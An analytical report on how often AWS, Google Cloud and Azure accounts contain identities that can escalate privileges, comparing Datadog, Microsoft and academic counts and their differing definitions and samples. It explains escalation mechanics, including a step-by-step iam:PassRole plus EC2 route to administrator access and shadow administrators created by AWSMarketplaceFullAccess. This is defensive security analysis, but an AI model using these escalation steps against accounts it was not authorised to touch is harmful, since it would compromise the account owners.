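# How often real cloud accounts contain permissions that allow privilege escalation

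## What counts as an escalation-capable permission, and how it is counted

Customers of the three largest cloud providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, send the provider a request whenever they want to do something such as start a machine or copy a database. The provider checks each request against permissions the customer has already set up. Privilege escalation means using permissions one already holds to gain others that nobody granted. Security companies, cloud providers and academics have tried to count how many identities in real accounts could do this. Their answers differ a good deal, partly because they count different things.

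Which permissions allow escalation matters because intruders seldom start with administrator access. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025), by a researcher at Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring and security software, describes the usual course of an attack. An attacker breaks into an internet-facing machine and steals the credentials it uses to access the rest of the cloud. What the attacker can do next depends on what those credentials allow.

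### Accounts, identities, roles and policies

An account is an isolated container for a customer's machines, data and permissions. Companies that follow the usual advice keep many accounts, typically one for each application and stage (testing, production), so that a break-in to one does not spread to the others.

An identity is anything a provider can authenticate and authorise: a person's user, a role, or a program's service account. A role is an identity with permissions but no permanent password or key. A person, program or outside account that takes on the role receives temporary credentials. A workload, meaning a program or machine running in the cloud, usually acts under a role.

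The three providers have different names for roughly the same things:

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container for resources | Account | Project | Subscription |
| Program's identity with a permanent key | IAM user with an access key | Service account with a key | App registration with a secret |
| Program's identity without a permanent key | IAM role | Service account attached to the workload | Managed identity |
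| Bundle of permissions | Policy | Role | Role definition |

Identity and access management (IAM) is the part of a cloud service that handles permissions. In Google Cloud and Azure, a "role" is a bundle of permissions assigned to an identity, whereas an AWS role is itself an identity. Most research on escalation concerns AWS and uses the word in the AWS sense.

A policy is a document that sets permissions. As AWS explains, each statement in a policy has an effect (allow or deny), a list of actions and usually the resources they apply to. It can also have a condition, such as requiring the person to have signed in with a second factor. For example, a statement might allow listing the files in one storage bucket. An asterisk means "all", so a statement that allows action `*` on resource `*` gives administrator access, meaning every action on every resource in the account. Customers can write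 their own policies or attach ready-made managed policies that AWS maintains.

An AWS role has permissions policies, which define what the role can do, and a trust policy, which defines who can assume it. Both matter for escalation, because how safe a powerful role is depends on who can assume it.

### Administrators, shadow administrators and the rest

Administrator access is fairly easy to find because it is visible in the policy itself. Shadow administrators are harder to find because they lack administrator access but can obtain it by privilege escalation. The 2023 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* separates these two groups and adds two more. Identities with excessive data access can, for example, list and read everything in the account's storage but not change anyone's permissions. Identities that allow lateral movement can be used to reach other machines, for example by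 opening a remote session on them.

Reports often combine different kinds of risky permissions in one headline figure. Datadog found that 23 percent of the virtual machines it examined in AWS had "administrator or highly sensitive permissions", but only 7.2 percent had permissions that allowed escalation to administrator. The largest group, at 20 percent, had excessive data access, and a single machine could fall into several groups. Quoting the 23 percent as the share of machines that can take over an account therefore overstates that share by a factor of about three. Access to every customer record is also serious, but it requires a different remedy.

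The borders between the groups are also somewhat arbitrary. Suppose an intruder moves from one machine to another, and the second runs under a stronger role. The intruder can now use the stronger role's credentials, which is escalation by any ordinary meaning. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, a preprint that they have since revised, would count it that way. They reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and sorted the ways of gaining permissions into five mechanisms:

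- asking the cloud for more permissions directly, for example by attaching a stronger policy to oneself;
- delegation, where one gets a cloud service to hand permissions to another entity;
- inheritance, such as adding oneself to a more powerful group;
- running code under another identity's permissions, for example by rewriting a program that already runs under a strong role;
- taking over credentials, for example by creating a new access key for somebody else's user.

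Delegation is by far the largest category, with 149 of the 219 extracted patterns. Under the paper's fourth mechanism, some of what Datadog classifies as lateral movement would count as escalation.

An escalation-capable permission is a permission or combination of permissions that is enough to gain new permissions, even if those fall short of administrator access. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025), which presents a public catalogue of escalation paths in AWS, separately records what an attacker needs to reach administrator access and what an attacker needs to gain only some new permissions. Counting permissions that allow any escalation will give a higher number than counting only those that lead to administrator access.

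### Two harmless permissions that are dangerous together

The best-known combination involves `iam:PassRole`, the permission to pass a role. A machine usually needs a role so that it can read from a database or write to storage. If AWS let developers attach any role they liked, anyone able to start a machine could start one with an administrator's powers. So when someone creates or changes a resource and gives it a role, AWS checks whether that person may pass that role.

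AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* lists three prerequisites for passing a role to a service. The person must have permission to pass that particular role, and no other policy may forbid it. The role's trust policy must allow the service to assume the role; for a virtual machine, that service is EC2. The person and the role must also belong to the same account.

Taken separately, the two permissions do very little. Someone who can only start machines gets a bare computer with no powers in the account (and runs up a bill). Someone who can only pass roles has nothing to pass them to, because passing a role is no action in its own right and takes place only as part of creating or changing something else. Someone who holds both can do the following:

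1. Find a role in the account that has administrator access and that EC2 may use.
2. Start a new machine and attach that role to it.
3. Log in to the machine, or give it a start-up script, and read out the role's temporary credentials.
4. Use those credentials as an administrator.

The account's own policies allow every request, and no software flaw is involved. The danger of the combination depends on which roles the holder may pass. If the policy names one weak role, the combination is harmless. If it has an asterisk instead, the holder may pass any role in the account, which AWS advises against in most cases. In an older post on the same permission, AWS gives the general rule that users should not be able to pass roles with more permissions than they already have.

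A customer can grant this combination without noticing by using the ready-made policy AWSMarketplaceFullAccess. AWS Marketplace is a shop for other companies' software, and AWS's guide for buyers recommends the policy to those who want "complete control of your subscriptions", which sounds like a purchasing task. AWS's fuller description mentions, at the end of a short list of abilities, access to EC2 and two other services for setting up and managing machines. The policy includes this access because much Marketplace software comes as a machine to start. Tafani-Dereeper points out that an attacker who controls an identity with this policy can launch a machine, assign it a privileged role and so gain full administrator access to the account.

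People do attach AWSMarketplaceFullAccess to users. For example, the set-up instructions in Actian's *Security*, written for a database product sold through the Marketplace, require customers' users to have the policy in order to subscribe and create machines. A company that follows such instructions makes those users shadow administrators if the account contains an administrator role that EC2 may use. A search for administrator access would not find them, because the policy's name doesn't suggest such access and the policy doesn't need to contain the statement "all actions on all resources".

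Activity logs are also of limited help. AWS does not log the passing of a role, because it is not a separate request. To learn whether anyone has used the permission, an investigator has to check the records of machines and programs that people created or changed to see which role each one received.

### From policies to a number

Every count of escalation-capable identities involves collecting the policies, working out what each identity can do, and then checking whether those permissions allow privilege escalation.

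Counting permissions starts with collecting them, which requires the account owner's consent. *SkyEye* (2025), a paper on mapping permissions in AWS, describes the task as a systematic survey of users, groups and their policies, including both policies written for a single user and shared ones. Hu and Khurshid cite industry surveys in which over 90 percent of organisations had concerns about sharing cloud configuration data with outsiders. So researchers mostly see the accounts of customers who have already bought and connected a security product.

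The second step is to work out each identity's effective permissions, meaning what it can do once all the rules are applied. Several policies usually apply to one identity, and AWS combines everything they allow. An explicit "deny" anywhere overrides an "allow", and guardrails can then restrict the permissions further.

A guardrail is a limit that sits above an identity's own policy and can block an action that the policy allows. AWS has two main kinds. A service control policy covers whole accounts within a company, and a permissions boundary covers a single user or role. Neither grants anything. In simplified form, leaving aside policies attached to resources such as storage buckets:

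effective permissions = (allowed by the identity's policies ∩ allowed by its boundary ∩ allowed by service control policies) − anything explicitly denied

The symbol ∩ means that an action must appear in all three sets. In AWS's example, a user's own policy allows her to create new users, but her boundary covers only storage, monitoring and virtual machines, so her attempt to create a user fails. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, service control policies restrict even identities that have the AdministratorAccess policy and the account's root user, its original owner login. They do not apply to anyone in the organisation's management account, or to the roles that AWS services create for their own use.

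Datadog's 2023 study left both kinds of guardrail out of its calculation. Guardrails only remove permissions, so leaving them out can only raise the count. AWS's default service control policy allows everything, so omitting it doesn't affect the count for a company that has never changed it. Other guardrails block only some escalations. For example, Tafani-Dereeper recommends a service control policy that forbids creating new users, as a way to get rid of permanent keys. It would stop every escalation that begins by creating a user with administrator access, but not one that begins by starting a machine with a powerful role attached. The size of the overstatement is hard to estimate without knowing how many companies have guardrails that block the particular paths being counted.

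### Lists and graphs

In the third step, the researcher compares effective permissions with a definition of what is dangerous. The simpler method uses a list, such as the 21 dangerous permissions and combinations that Spencer Gietzen of the security firm Rhino Security Labs published in 2018. Many tools still use that list or a similar one. The program marks each identity that holds a listed permission or combination, such as permission both to pass any role and to start a machine.

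Lists of escalation paths become outdated because AWS keeps adding services, many of which can take a role and run code under it. The catalogue from Datadog Security Labs had reached 65 paths by December 2025, and the open-source tools it compared all missed 27 of them (42 percent). In a 2021 test, four such tools found between 14 and 22 of 31 known paths. These shares of paths are not shares of identities, because a role with very broad permissions will usually match several combinations, and a tool that misses one may catch the role by another. The identities missed are more likely to be those with a few unusual permissions. Datadog's 2023 list also covered only permissions granted on all resources, so it would have missed a role allowed to pass one named administrator role, even though the holder of such a role could do the same damage.

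A list can also overcount. Datadog Security Labs describes several cases in which an attacker gains little or nothing from the permission to change the code of programs in Lambda, the AWS service that runs small programs on demand. If the account has no such programs, the permission is useless. If there are programs but none has a role, the attacker gains no new permissions. If none of their roles is an administrator's, the attacker has no direct way to get administrator access. And if nothing runs the altered program, the attacker's code never runs. A tool that checks only for the permission counts all of these accounts as vulnerable.

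The other method is to search a graph that links two identities when one can obtain the other's permissions. The 2019 breach at the American bank Capital One, which exposed over 100 million customer records, shows why chains of links matter. The attacker controlled a machine whose role could take on a second role, and the second role could read the stored data. A tool that checks only the first role finds no permission to read anything.

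Hu and Khurshid's version works as follows. Let *A*(*e*) be the set of permissions that identity *e* holds. If there is an active link from *e*₁ to *e*₂, then *e*₂ receives everything that *e*₁ has:

*A*′(*e*₂) = *A*(*e*₂) ∪ *A*(*e*₁)

The program applies this rule across the whole map repeatedly until no set grows. It then simulates an attacker using permissions that create new links, such as the permission to add oneself to a group, recalculates the sets, and repeats. An escalation exists if some sequence of these steps adds the target permission to the attacker's set.

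They compared this method with three existing tools. Two of those, Pacu and Cloudsplaining, match against lists, and the third, PMapper, searches a graph but follows only the ways in which users and roles can sign in as one another. The shares of escalations missed were:

| Test set | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining | Hu and Khurshid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 artificial configurations | 12% | 20% | 26% | 0% |
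| 31 public test cases | 29% | 32% | 39% | 0% |
| 2 real company configurations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The alarming result in the last row rests on two configurations from one security start-up, both of which contained chains of five or more steps. They show that long chains occur in real companies and that these tools miss them, but two cases cannot establish how common such chains are. The perfect score on the artificial configurations is less surprising because a language model generated them partly from the same published attack techniques that the researchers had consulted for their patterns. Hu and Khurshid also claim that their method raises no false alarms. That holds for the configuration as they model it, but the model consists of identities, permissions and links, with no separate term for guardrails.

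Some commercial and open-source products now use graph search. Datadog's *AWS IAM role without administrative access has a direct privilege-escalation path* documents a rule that follows links from an ordinary role to an administrator. Prowler's *Attack Paths* describes a similar feature in an open-source scanner, which finds chains that the scanner's individual checks cannot. A company that switches from a list to a graph may well see its count of shadow administrators rise sharply even though its accounts have not changed.

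### A percentage of what?

Even when two studies agree on which permissions are dangerous, their percentages may refer to different things. The unit may be the identity, which includes people, roles and programs, or it may be the role alone. It may also be the machine, in which case one bad role attached to 400 machines counts 400 times. Studies of outside vendors often count integrations, the connections through which a vendor's account can take on a role in the customer's account. Some studies count organisations, usually those with at least one bad case, and a company with thousands of roles is far more likely to have one than a company with ten.

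Datadog's 2023 study contains a small example from a related subject. AWS lets customers require machines to fetch their credentials through a safer method called IMDSv2. Customers required it on 21 percent of the machines in the sample. Datadog also averaged the share across organisations, so that those with huge numbers of machines would not dominate, and got 25 percent.

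## Datadog's counts of overprivileged machines, 2022 to 2026

Datadog has studied its customers' cloud accounts every year since 2022. In the 2023 edition, 7.2 percent of AWS virtual machines could escalate to administrator, compared with 2.8 percent in the 2024 edition. The fall could reflect a real change in the accounts, a different set of customers, or a different way of counting, so comparing the percentages requires checking the samples and definitions.

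### The 2022 study

Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) covered only AWS and drew on thousands of accounts at more than 600 organisations that used the company's cloud security product. It counted old and unused access keys, users who signed in without a second factor, storage open to the public, and machines that did not require IMDSv2, the safer way of fetching credentials. It did not measure what the machines had permission to do.

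The IMDSv2 result concerns credential theft. Customers had left 93 percent of machines open to the older method, which an attacker can abuse by tricking a web application into fetching the machine's credentials. The potential damage depends on the role behind those credentials, and the 2022 study has no figures on that. Its closest measure is a count of permanent keys for the root user, who can do anything in an account. About 10 percent of organisations and 3 percent of accounts had such a key.

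In 2022 Datadog acknowledged that a sample of its own customers was biased, but it believed the results represented AWS users worldwide because the customers varied widely in region, industry, size and experience. In 2023 it wrote that its data was "likely skewed toward the positive", since the organisations using its security product were more mature. The 2023 view is more plausible, because however much the customers vary, they all pay for a tool that looks for these mistakes.

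### What put a machine into the 2023 count

For the 2023 edition, Datadog added Azure and Google Cloud and expanded to thousands of organisations, all still customers of the security product. In AWS, it examined EC2 instances, which are virtual machines, and tested the policies of the role each one ran under.

A role counted as an administrator role if it had AWS's own AdministratorAccess policy or a customer-written policy that allowed all actions on all resources without conditions. Only 1.5 percent of machines had such a role.

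To identify roles that allow privilege escalation, Datadog checked each role against a list of permission combinations. Six of the combinations start with creating a new user. An intruder on a machine with one of these could create a user, attach an administrator's policy to it, and generate an access key to act as that user. The other versions add the new user to a group or set a password for it. Seven more combinations pair permission to pass a role with permission to create something that runs under that role, such as a virtual machine or a small program in Lambda.

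The permission combinations that allow creating a user work in any account where no guardrail forbids them. Those that allow passing a role lead to administrator access only if the account contains an administrator role that the relevant service is allowed to assume. Datadog did not require such a role in its count, yet it described the whole 7.2 percent as machines from which an attacker could gain full administrative access. Some of these machines probably gave an attacker less access than that.

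The test also missed machines, because it recognised a combination of permissions only on the resource `*`. Read literally, that rule skips even a policy that uses a name pattern to allow passing every role in the account. The test might also miss a machine whose weak role could assume a strong one, as in the Capital One breach.

Leaving out guardrails had the opposite effect. The security newsletter tl;dr sec, summarising the 2025 edition, reported that only 40 percent of organisations in AWS used service control policies. If the share was no higher in 2023, at least three in five organisations had no such policy to block an escalation, so the omission made no difference for them unless they used permissions boundaries. But large companies are probably more likely to have service control policies, and they run most of the machines, so the share of machines in organisations with these policies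 could be well above 40 percent.

Datadog found permissions for lateral movement on 5.4 percent of machines. In its 2024 notes, Datadog lists `ssm:SendCommand`, which lets the holder run commands remotely on other machines, as one of these permissions. In 2026 Datadog described a variant of Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through software packages. The variant uses the same permission to run its code on customers' machines.

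Datadog put 20 percent of machines in the group with excessive data access because their roles could find and read everything in an account's storage, databases or password store. Some of the routes it counted are indirect. For example, a role that can list disk backups and change who may use them can share those backups with an outside account. Many machines probably end up in this group through convenience. A developer whose program needs one file from one storage bucket may well attach AWS's ready-made AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess policy, which puts the machine in this group because it covers every bucket.

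The four shares add up to 34 percent, but only 23 percent of machines fell into any group, so the groups overlap heavily. About 3 percent of machines were in at least one group but did not have excessive data access. At least about 4 of the 7.2 percentage points for escalation must therefore come from machines that also had excessive data access. This suggests that many of these roles had broadly loose policies, rather than careful ones with a single hidden flaw.

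The escalation figure very likely includes administrators, since they hold every permission on the list. The 2024 notes also name AdministratorAccess among the policies that qualify a machine for both lateral movement and data access. If Datadog counted escalation the same way, shadow administrators in the strict sense were 5.7 percent of machines in 2023 rather than 7.2 percent.

These figures do not measure how easily an intruder could get onto a machine. In the same edition, Datadog found that 7 percent of EC2 instances had at least one port open to the internet. If open ports and permissions that allow escalation were unrelated, about 0.5 percent of instances would have had both. Datadog did not publish the overlap, so the true figure could be higher or lower. An attacker can also reach a web application on a machine without a public address if another system forwards visitors' requests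 to it.

### From 7.2 to 2.8 percent

Datadog repeated the count with data from September 2024:

| Share of EC2 instances with | 2023 | 2024 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator access | 1.5% | under 1% | over a third |
| Permissions to escalate to administrator | 7.2% | 2.8% | 61% |
| Permissions for lateral movement | 5.4% | 4.3% | 20% |
| Excessive data access | 20% | 17.6% | 12% |
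| Any of these | 23% | over 18% | about a fifth |

Datadog's smaller 2024 figures are shares of all machines, even though it introduces them with "Among these" after writing that over 18 percent of machines are overprivileged. If 17.6 percent were a share of the overprivileged machines, most of those machines would have none of the listed problems.

Some readers got the figures wrong. Low Orbit Security's summary of the 2024 edition reported the 2.8 percent as about 3 percent with "full admin access", which is roughly three times the real share or more. It also described the figure as a share of accounts, although Datadog had counted machines. The summary fairly pointed out that the data leaves out companies that cannot afford Datadog's products, and that their accounts may well be in a worse state.

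Datadog noted the decrease in AWS but gave no cause. Its 2023 sample consisted of customers of its security product, and in 2024 it added customers of its infrastructure monitoring and log products. If security customers keep their accounts more secure than others, as Datadog assumes, adding the other customers should have raised the share of machines that allow privilege escalation. The share fell, so under that assumption the original customers improved more than the published figures show.

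That assumption could be wrong. Companies that buy a security product may have bigger and older accounts, with more roles to get wrong. So suppose that nothing improved and that 7.2 percent of the security customers' machines could still escalate in 2024. Let *w* be the share of the 2024 machines that belonged to newcomers, and *r* the percentage of those machines that could escalate. Then

7.2 × (1 − *w*) + *r* × *w* = 2.8, so *w* = 4.4 / (7.2 − *r*)

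For the change of sample to explain the whole fall, the newcomers must have owned 61 percent of all machines in the sample if none of their machines allowed privilege escalation, or 85 percent if 2 percent did. Datadog is a monitoring company first, so the newcomers may well have brought most of the machines. But the share of machines that allowed escalation would also have to be at least two and a half times as high among customers who had bought a security product as among the newcomers. This is hard to believe, so the change of sample is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

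New customers may also have diluted the shares by bringing many machines that run under no role, since Datadog reports shares of all machines, including any without a role. That would shrink every row of the table by the same proportion. Data access shrank by only 12 percent, and a cut of that size would have left escalation at 6.3 percent. Dilution could explain more of the drop in escalation only if data access became more common at the same time and hid the effect.

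Changes at a few large customers are harder to rule out as the cause of the 4.4-point fall. Datadog's figure is a share of machines, so if one customer ran 5 percent of the machines in the sample under a single escalation-capable role, correcting that role would lower the figure by more than the entire fall. Datadog published neither the number of machines nor an average across organisations. For IMDSv2, it did publish both the share of machines and the average across organisations in 2024. Customers required that safer method on 32 percent of all machines, while the average organisation required it on 47 percent of its own. The gap had been 4 points a year earlier. Customers with the largest fleets evidently behave differently from the typical customer, and they dominate any count of machines.

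Datadog's 2024 list of permissions that mark a machine as having excessive data access contains all ten combinations from 2023 and one new entry. A longer list can only raise the count, so the addition cannot explain the modest fall in the data access row. It is unclear whether Datadog kept its escalation list the same in 2024 or still ignored guardrails. A change to either could explain why escalation fell steeply while data access fell only modestly. A guardrail that bans creating users, for example, blocks many escalations but does not stop a machine from reading storage.

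The figures in every row fell, so there was probably some real improvement, but the size of the drop, 61 percent, is much less certain. A company that wants to know whether its own record is normal would do better to use the range from these two editions, somewhere between 3 and 7 percent of machines, than to assume that the problem more than halved in a year.

### Google Cloud's default service account

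Datadog found in 2023 that 37 percent of virtual machines in Google Cloud had sensitive permissions. Of all machines, 20 percent had "editor" permissions on the whole project, and another 17 percent could read all of the project's storage. In 2024 Datadog reported 13 percent with editor permissions and 20 percent with read access to all storage, for a total of 33 percent.

Almost all of this results from one default. A Google Cloud machine without its own service account can run under the project's Compute Engine default service account. Unless the customer has switched this off, Google automatically grants that account the editor role, which allows it to change most things in the project. Datadog describes the result in its notes as administrator privileges on the project, although an editor cannot grant permissions as freely as an owner can. In AWS, by contrast, a machine has no permissions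 until somebody attaches a role to it.

Each machine also has an access scope, a setting that limits what the machine can do with the account's permissions. The `cloud-platform` scope imposes no limit, so an intruder on a machine with it could do everything the editor role allows. On a machine with the `devstorage.read_only` scope, an intruder could only read storage, even though the account is the same. Datadog's two groups correspond to these two scopes.

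Datadog called the headline fall from 37 to 33 percent small, but machines with editor permissions, the more dangerous group, fell by about a third. Machines that could only read storage became more common. Customers may have moved some machines from the unlimited scope to the narrower one, and the wider sample may also have changed the mix. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

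The Google figures take customers' protections into account better than the AWS ones do. Datadog left out Google projects whose default account did not hold the editor or owner role, so customers who had used Google's policy to stop the automatic grant were not counted unless the account still held one of those roles. The 2023 AWS count ignored comparable protections.

The Google count is narrower, though, because it covers only the default account. Datadog did not count machines whose owners created a separate service account and gave it the editor role, which are just as dangerous. Datadog (2023) reported 37 percent for Google Cloud next to 23 percent for AWS, and a year later Datadog reported 33 percent next to "more than 18%". The Google figures count a default that customers failed to change, while the AWS figures count a range of permissions that customers granted themselves, so the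 pairs don't show which customers are more careless.

Defaults of this kind last a long time. Brad Geesaman, a security engineer quoted in Datadog's 2023 edition, points out that overprivileged roles are harder to tighten once a system is deployed and working. By then nobody knows for certain which permissions the program needs, and removing one may break it. Datadog recommends stopping the automatic grant with an organisation-wide policy and giving machines a service account other than the default.

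These machine counts exclude Azure. Datadog says it would need to see both a customer's machines and its identities in Entra ID, Microsoft's directory service, and too few customers had connected both.

### Machines that run many programs at once

In 2024 Datadog also counted machines in Kubernetes clusters. Kubernetes runs programs in small units called pods, which it spreads over a group of machines called nodes. One node often holds dozens of applications. Amazon's hosted version of Kubernetes is EKS and Google's is GKE.

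A node's permissions matter more when pods share it. By default, an intruder who takes over one pod can obtain the node's credentials and use them against the rest of the cloud account. A flaw in an unimportant internal tool can therefore give an intruder the node's role, even if that role was meant for something else.

Datadog found that 10 percent of EKS clusters had a risky node role, using the same tests as for single machines, which were administrator access, escalation, lateral movement or excessive data access. The share was 15 percent for GKE, under a stricter definition that counted a cluster only if its nodes' service account had the editor or owner role on the project. Read access to all storage, for example, was enough for a cluster to count in AWS but not in Google Cloud.

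Datadog counted clusters rather than machines, and in EKS one overprivileged node group was enough to count the whole cluster. This should make the AWS figure higher than a count of machines would be, yet it is lower than the 18 percent for EC2 instances in general. Perhaps cluster nodes more often run under standard roles that grant little beyond what a node needs. Datadog considered only managed node groups, where AWS looks after the machines, and clusters that customers manage more themselves may be worse.

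In GKE, 6 percent of clusters were overprivileged because of the default service account and 9 percent because of an account that the customer managed, so the default caused fewer than half of the cases. If the same holds for ordinary virtual machines in Google Cloud, the machine count, which looks only at the default account, leaves out many machines with editor permissions.

### What happened to the count after 2024

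In a social media post announcing the October 2025 edition, Datadog Security Labs (2025) reported that 23 percent of Google Cloud virtual machines and 11 percent of GKE clusters were overprivileged. The share of machines had fallen from 37 to 33 percent over the two previous editions, and the share of clusters was down from 15 percent. According to tl;dr sec, the cause was still "most often" the default service account, which suggests that the 2025 figures include other accounts too. If Datadog widened the machine count in this way, the like-for-like improvement since 2024 would be larger than the reported 10 points. Neither summary gives the split between editor permissions and storage reading, which was important in the 2024 figures.

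No AWS figure was found to compare with the 2.8 percent. Datadog (2025) gave none in its press release, which focuses on guardrails and old access keys. Tafani-Dereeper also gives no percentages for AWS machines, though he lists "Organizations continue to run risky workloads" among the findings and advises customers to compare the permissions they have granted with those their programs use. The comparison for AWS therefore ends in 2024.

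The November 2026 edition has no figures on machine privileges for any cloud. Datadog again drew on data from thousands of organisations that use its monitoring, log or security products, but this time it studied software vulnerabilities, credentials for AI services, malware in software packages, automated deployment and restrictions on where credentials may be used.

Datadog reports that the median number of high or critical vulnerabilities per cloud workload rose from 4 in February 2026 to 16 in November, which it attributes to AI models that are good at finding flaws. The count covers known flaws in third-party software, so part of the increase comes from old flaws that were only recently discovered. Attackers can still use these once they are public. A machine's permissions matter more when there are more ways to break into it, but the newest AWS count of those permissions is two years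 old.

### Machines in the management account

One related figure does run up to 2026. Companies with many AWS accounts can group them using AWS Organizations, and one becomes the management account. By design, that account can reach every other account in the group, and service control policies do not apply to it. AWS therefore recommends keeping ordinary programs out of it.

In 2024 Datadog found that at least 6 percent of organisations ran EC2 instances in their management account. It reported 9 percent for 2025 and 14 percent for 2026, so the share more than doubled in two years. Over the same period, the overprivileged share of machines in Google Cloud fell.

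Datadog believes that companies get into this position by switching on AWS Organizations in the account where their production systems already run, which makes that account the management account with all its machines still in it. If so, the rise could be a side effect of companies adopting a recommended practice in the wrong order. Adoption has grown. Datadog reported in a press release that 86 percent of companies had several accounts within an AWS Organization in 2025, and it says that 96 percent used the service in 2026. If 10 percent of companies were newcomers, about half of them would have to have left machines in the management account to explain the whole 5-point rise. However, the 2026 figure would include companies with a single account in their AWS Organization and the 2025 figure would not, so there may have been fewer newcomers.

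The denominator is also a little unclear. For the 2024 figure, Datadog looked for machines only among customers who had connected their management account to its products. If it divided by those customers, the figure would be too high, because companies have more reason to connect an account that contains something to monitor. If it divided by all its customers, the figure would be too low, which may be why it wrote "at least".

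A machine in the management account also may not have a role that allows escalation. If it has no role, or one that can only write to a single log, an intruder who compromises it gains a foothold in that account but no direct control over the others. Datadog correctly writes that a single compromised workload there can lead to the compromise of the entire organisation, but it won't always. The 14 percent is the share of organisations with at least one machine in the management account, and it doesn't show how many of them have one there whose role allows escalation. The 2.8 percent from 2024 doesn't show this either, because it is a share of machines in all kinds of accounts.

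## Microsoft's and Unit 42's counts of full access and unused permissions

Datadog counted machines according to what each machine's role would let an intruder do. Microsoft and the security company Palo Alto Networks counted the identities in customers' clouds, including people, and compared the permissions those identities held with the permissions they used. Their figures look far worse. Datadog found administrator access on 1.5 percent of AWS machines in 2023, while Microsoft reported that more than half of identities had access to everything.

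### Three reports with different samples

Microsoft's series began with the *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021), which drew on risk assessments at more than 150 organisations. The *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) used more than 500 risk assessments. The *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) instead used data from customers of Entra Permissions Management, Microsoft's product for tracking who can do what in a cloud, and reported 209 million identities among them during 2023. All three reports cover AWS, Azure and Google Cloud.

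| | 2021 report | 2023 report | 2024 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of granted permissions used | Under 5%, for over 90% of identities | 1% | 2% |
| Identities with full access | No figure | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Inactive identities | No figure | Over 60% | No figure |
| Inactive workload identities | Over 40% | Over 80% | 40% |
| Total number of permissions | Over 40,000 | Over 40,000 | Over 51,000 |

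The two later reports define an inactive identity as one that had used none of its permissions for 90 days. Microsoft did not specify a period in 2021.

Microsoft offered its risk assessments as free scans, according to Simons's announcement on the company's blog, *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks report now published* (2023). Many companies in the first two reports were therefore probably trying out the product, whereas those in the 2024 report were already customers and may have had time to clean up their permissions.

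This makes the figures for inactive workload identities hard to interpret. They went from over 40 percent to over 80 percent and back to 40 percent. Microsoft credited the drop to its own product, which had given customers a better view of their identities. That may be partly true, but a company that has just been scanned for the first time will usually have more forgotten identities than one that has used the product for a year. The earlier doubling also shows how much the figure can vary between samples.

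Microsoft published one comparison that follows the same customers over time. Customers who had used the product since 2022 improved by 21 points on its "permissions creep index", which combines the number of unused high-risk permissions an identity has with the number of resources it can reach. The size of that improvement is hard to judge without the starting score or the number of customers. The comparison also leaves out customers who stopped using the product, who probably fixed the least.

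### What makes an identity "super"

In 2023 Microsoft defined super admins as users or workloads with access to all permissions and all resources. The 2024 report calls them super identities and adds that the access extends "across your entire cloud estate".

The longer definition, read literally, would exclude most administrators, because a company with 100 AWS accounts normally has separate administrator roles in each, and none of them controls the other 99. It is hard to believe that half of all identities could control every account their company has in every cloud. Microsoft probably counted account by account, since it also warns about any single AWS account, Azure subscription or Google Cloud project that has multiple super identities.

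A super identity already has full access, and the definition does not cover shadow administrators. The super identity figures are therefore counts of administrators, and the comparable Datadog figure is its 1.5 percent for administrators, not its 7.2 percent for escalation.

Microsoft did not publish the test it applied to policies. The 2023 report puts the share of super admins at over 45 percent in Azure and over 70 percent in Google Cloud, and has no figure for AWS. Google Cloud's high share could come from default service accounts with the editor role. If Microsoft treated editors as super admins, much of the 70 percent would consist of unchanged defaults. If it counted only owners, 70 percent would be surprisingly high.

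Microsoft reported that super admins used under 2 percent of their permissions. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Suggests Tracking Cloud Permissions in 2023 Report* (2023) misstated this as under 2 percent of super admins "actually got used", which would mean that nearly all of them were dormant.

### People and programs

Some of Microsoft's figures contradict each other if they all describe one pool of identities. According to the 2023 report, programs outnumbered people by ten to one, over half of identities were super admins, and more than 40 percent of super admins were programs. In a pool of 110 identities, for example, 10 would be people, 100 would be programs, and more than 55 would be super admins. If 40 percent of the super admins were programs, more than 33 would have to be people, but there are only 10 people. Programs would have to make up at least 82 percent of super admins. "More than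 40 percent" would technically still be true, but it would be a strange way to describe 82 percent, and Simons gave the share as 40 percent.

The 2024 report has a similar problem. It counts 34.5 million human identities and 174.3 million workload identities, or about five programs per person, but it also states that there are ten programs per person. It reports three people for every seven programs among super identities. If half of all 209 million identities were super identities, about 31 million people would have had full access, or 91 percent of the people in the sample, compared with 42 percent of the programs.

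A likely explanation is that Microsoft averaged some of the figures across organisations. In a blog post about the 2024 report, Microsoft (2024) attributed the split of three to seven to "the average organization". In such an average, a firm with 30 identities counts as much as one with 3 million, and a small firm may well give everyone full access. Microsoft also reported that small and medium-sized businesses had 50 programs for every person, so company size affects these ratios. If the "over 50 percent" is also an average across organisations, multiplying it by 209 million does not give the number of super identities. The typical identity in the sample probably belongs to a large company and may be much less likely than 50 percent to have full access.

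Microsoft's trend for this split is also doubtful. Microsoft wrote in 2024 that programs had gone from 60 percent of super identities in 2022 to 70 percent in 2023, but its earlier report had put them at just over 40 percent of super admins. Either Microsoft swapped people and programs in one of the reports or it recalculated the older figure. Programs' share rose by 10 points if the 2024 report's figure for 2022 is right, and by about 30 if the earlier report's figure is.

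### What the 40,000 and 51,000 permissions are

In 2021 and 2023 Microsoft wrote that over 40,000 permissions "can be granted" to identities on the main cloud platforms. This is the number of different actions that AWS, Azure and Google Cloud let customers allow or forbid. The 2024 report instead refers to 51,000 permissions "granted" to the 209 million identities and compares this with the previous year's 40,000.

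The 51,000 must be a number of different permissions, as before. It cannot be a total of grants, because that would leave one grant for every 4,100 identities, and a single AWS administrator holds every AWS permission. One super identity in each cloud is enough to hold the entire catalogue, so the number of permissions that somebody holds should match the number that exist. The rise from 40,000 to 51,000 therefore mostly reflects providers adding services and finer controls. It doesn't show that customers were granting permissions more freely.

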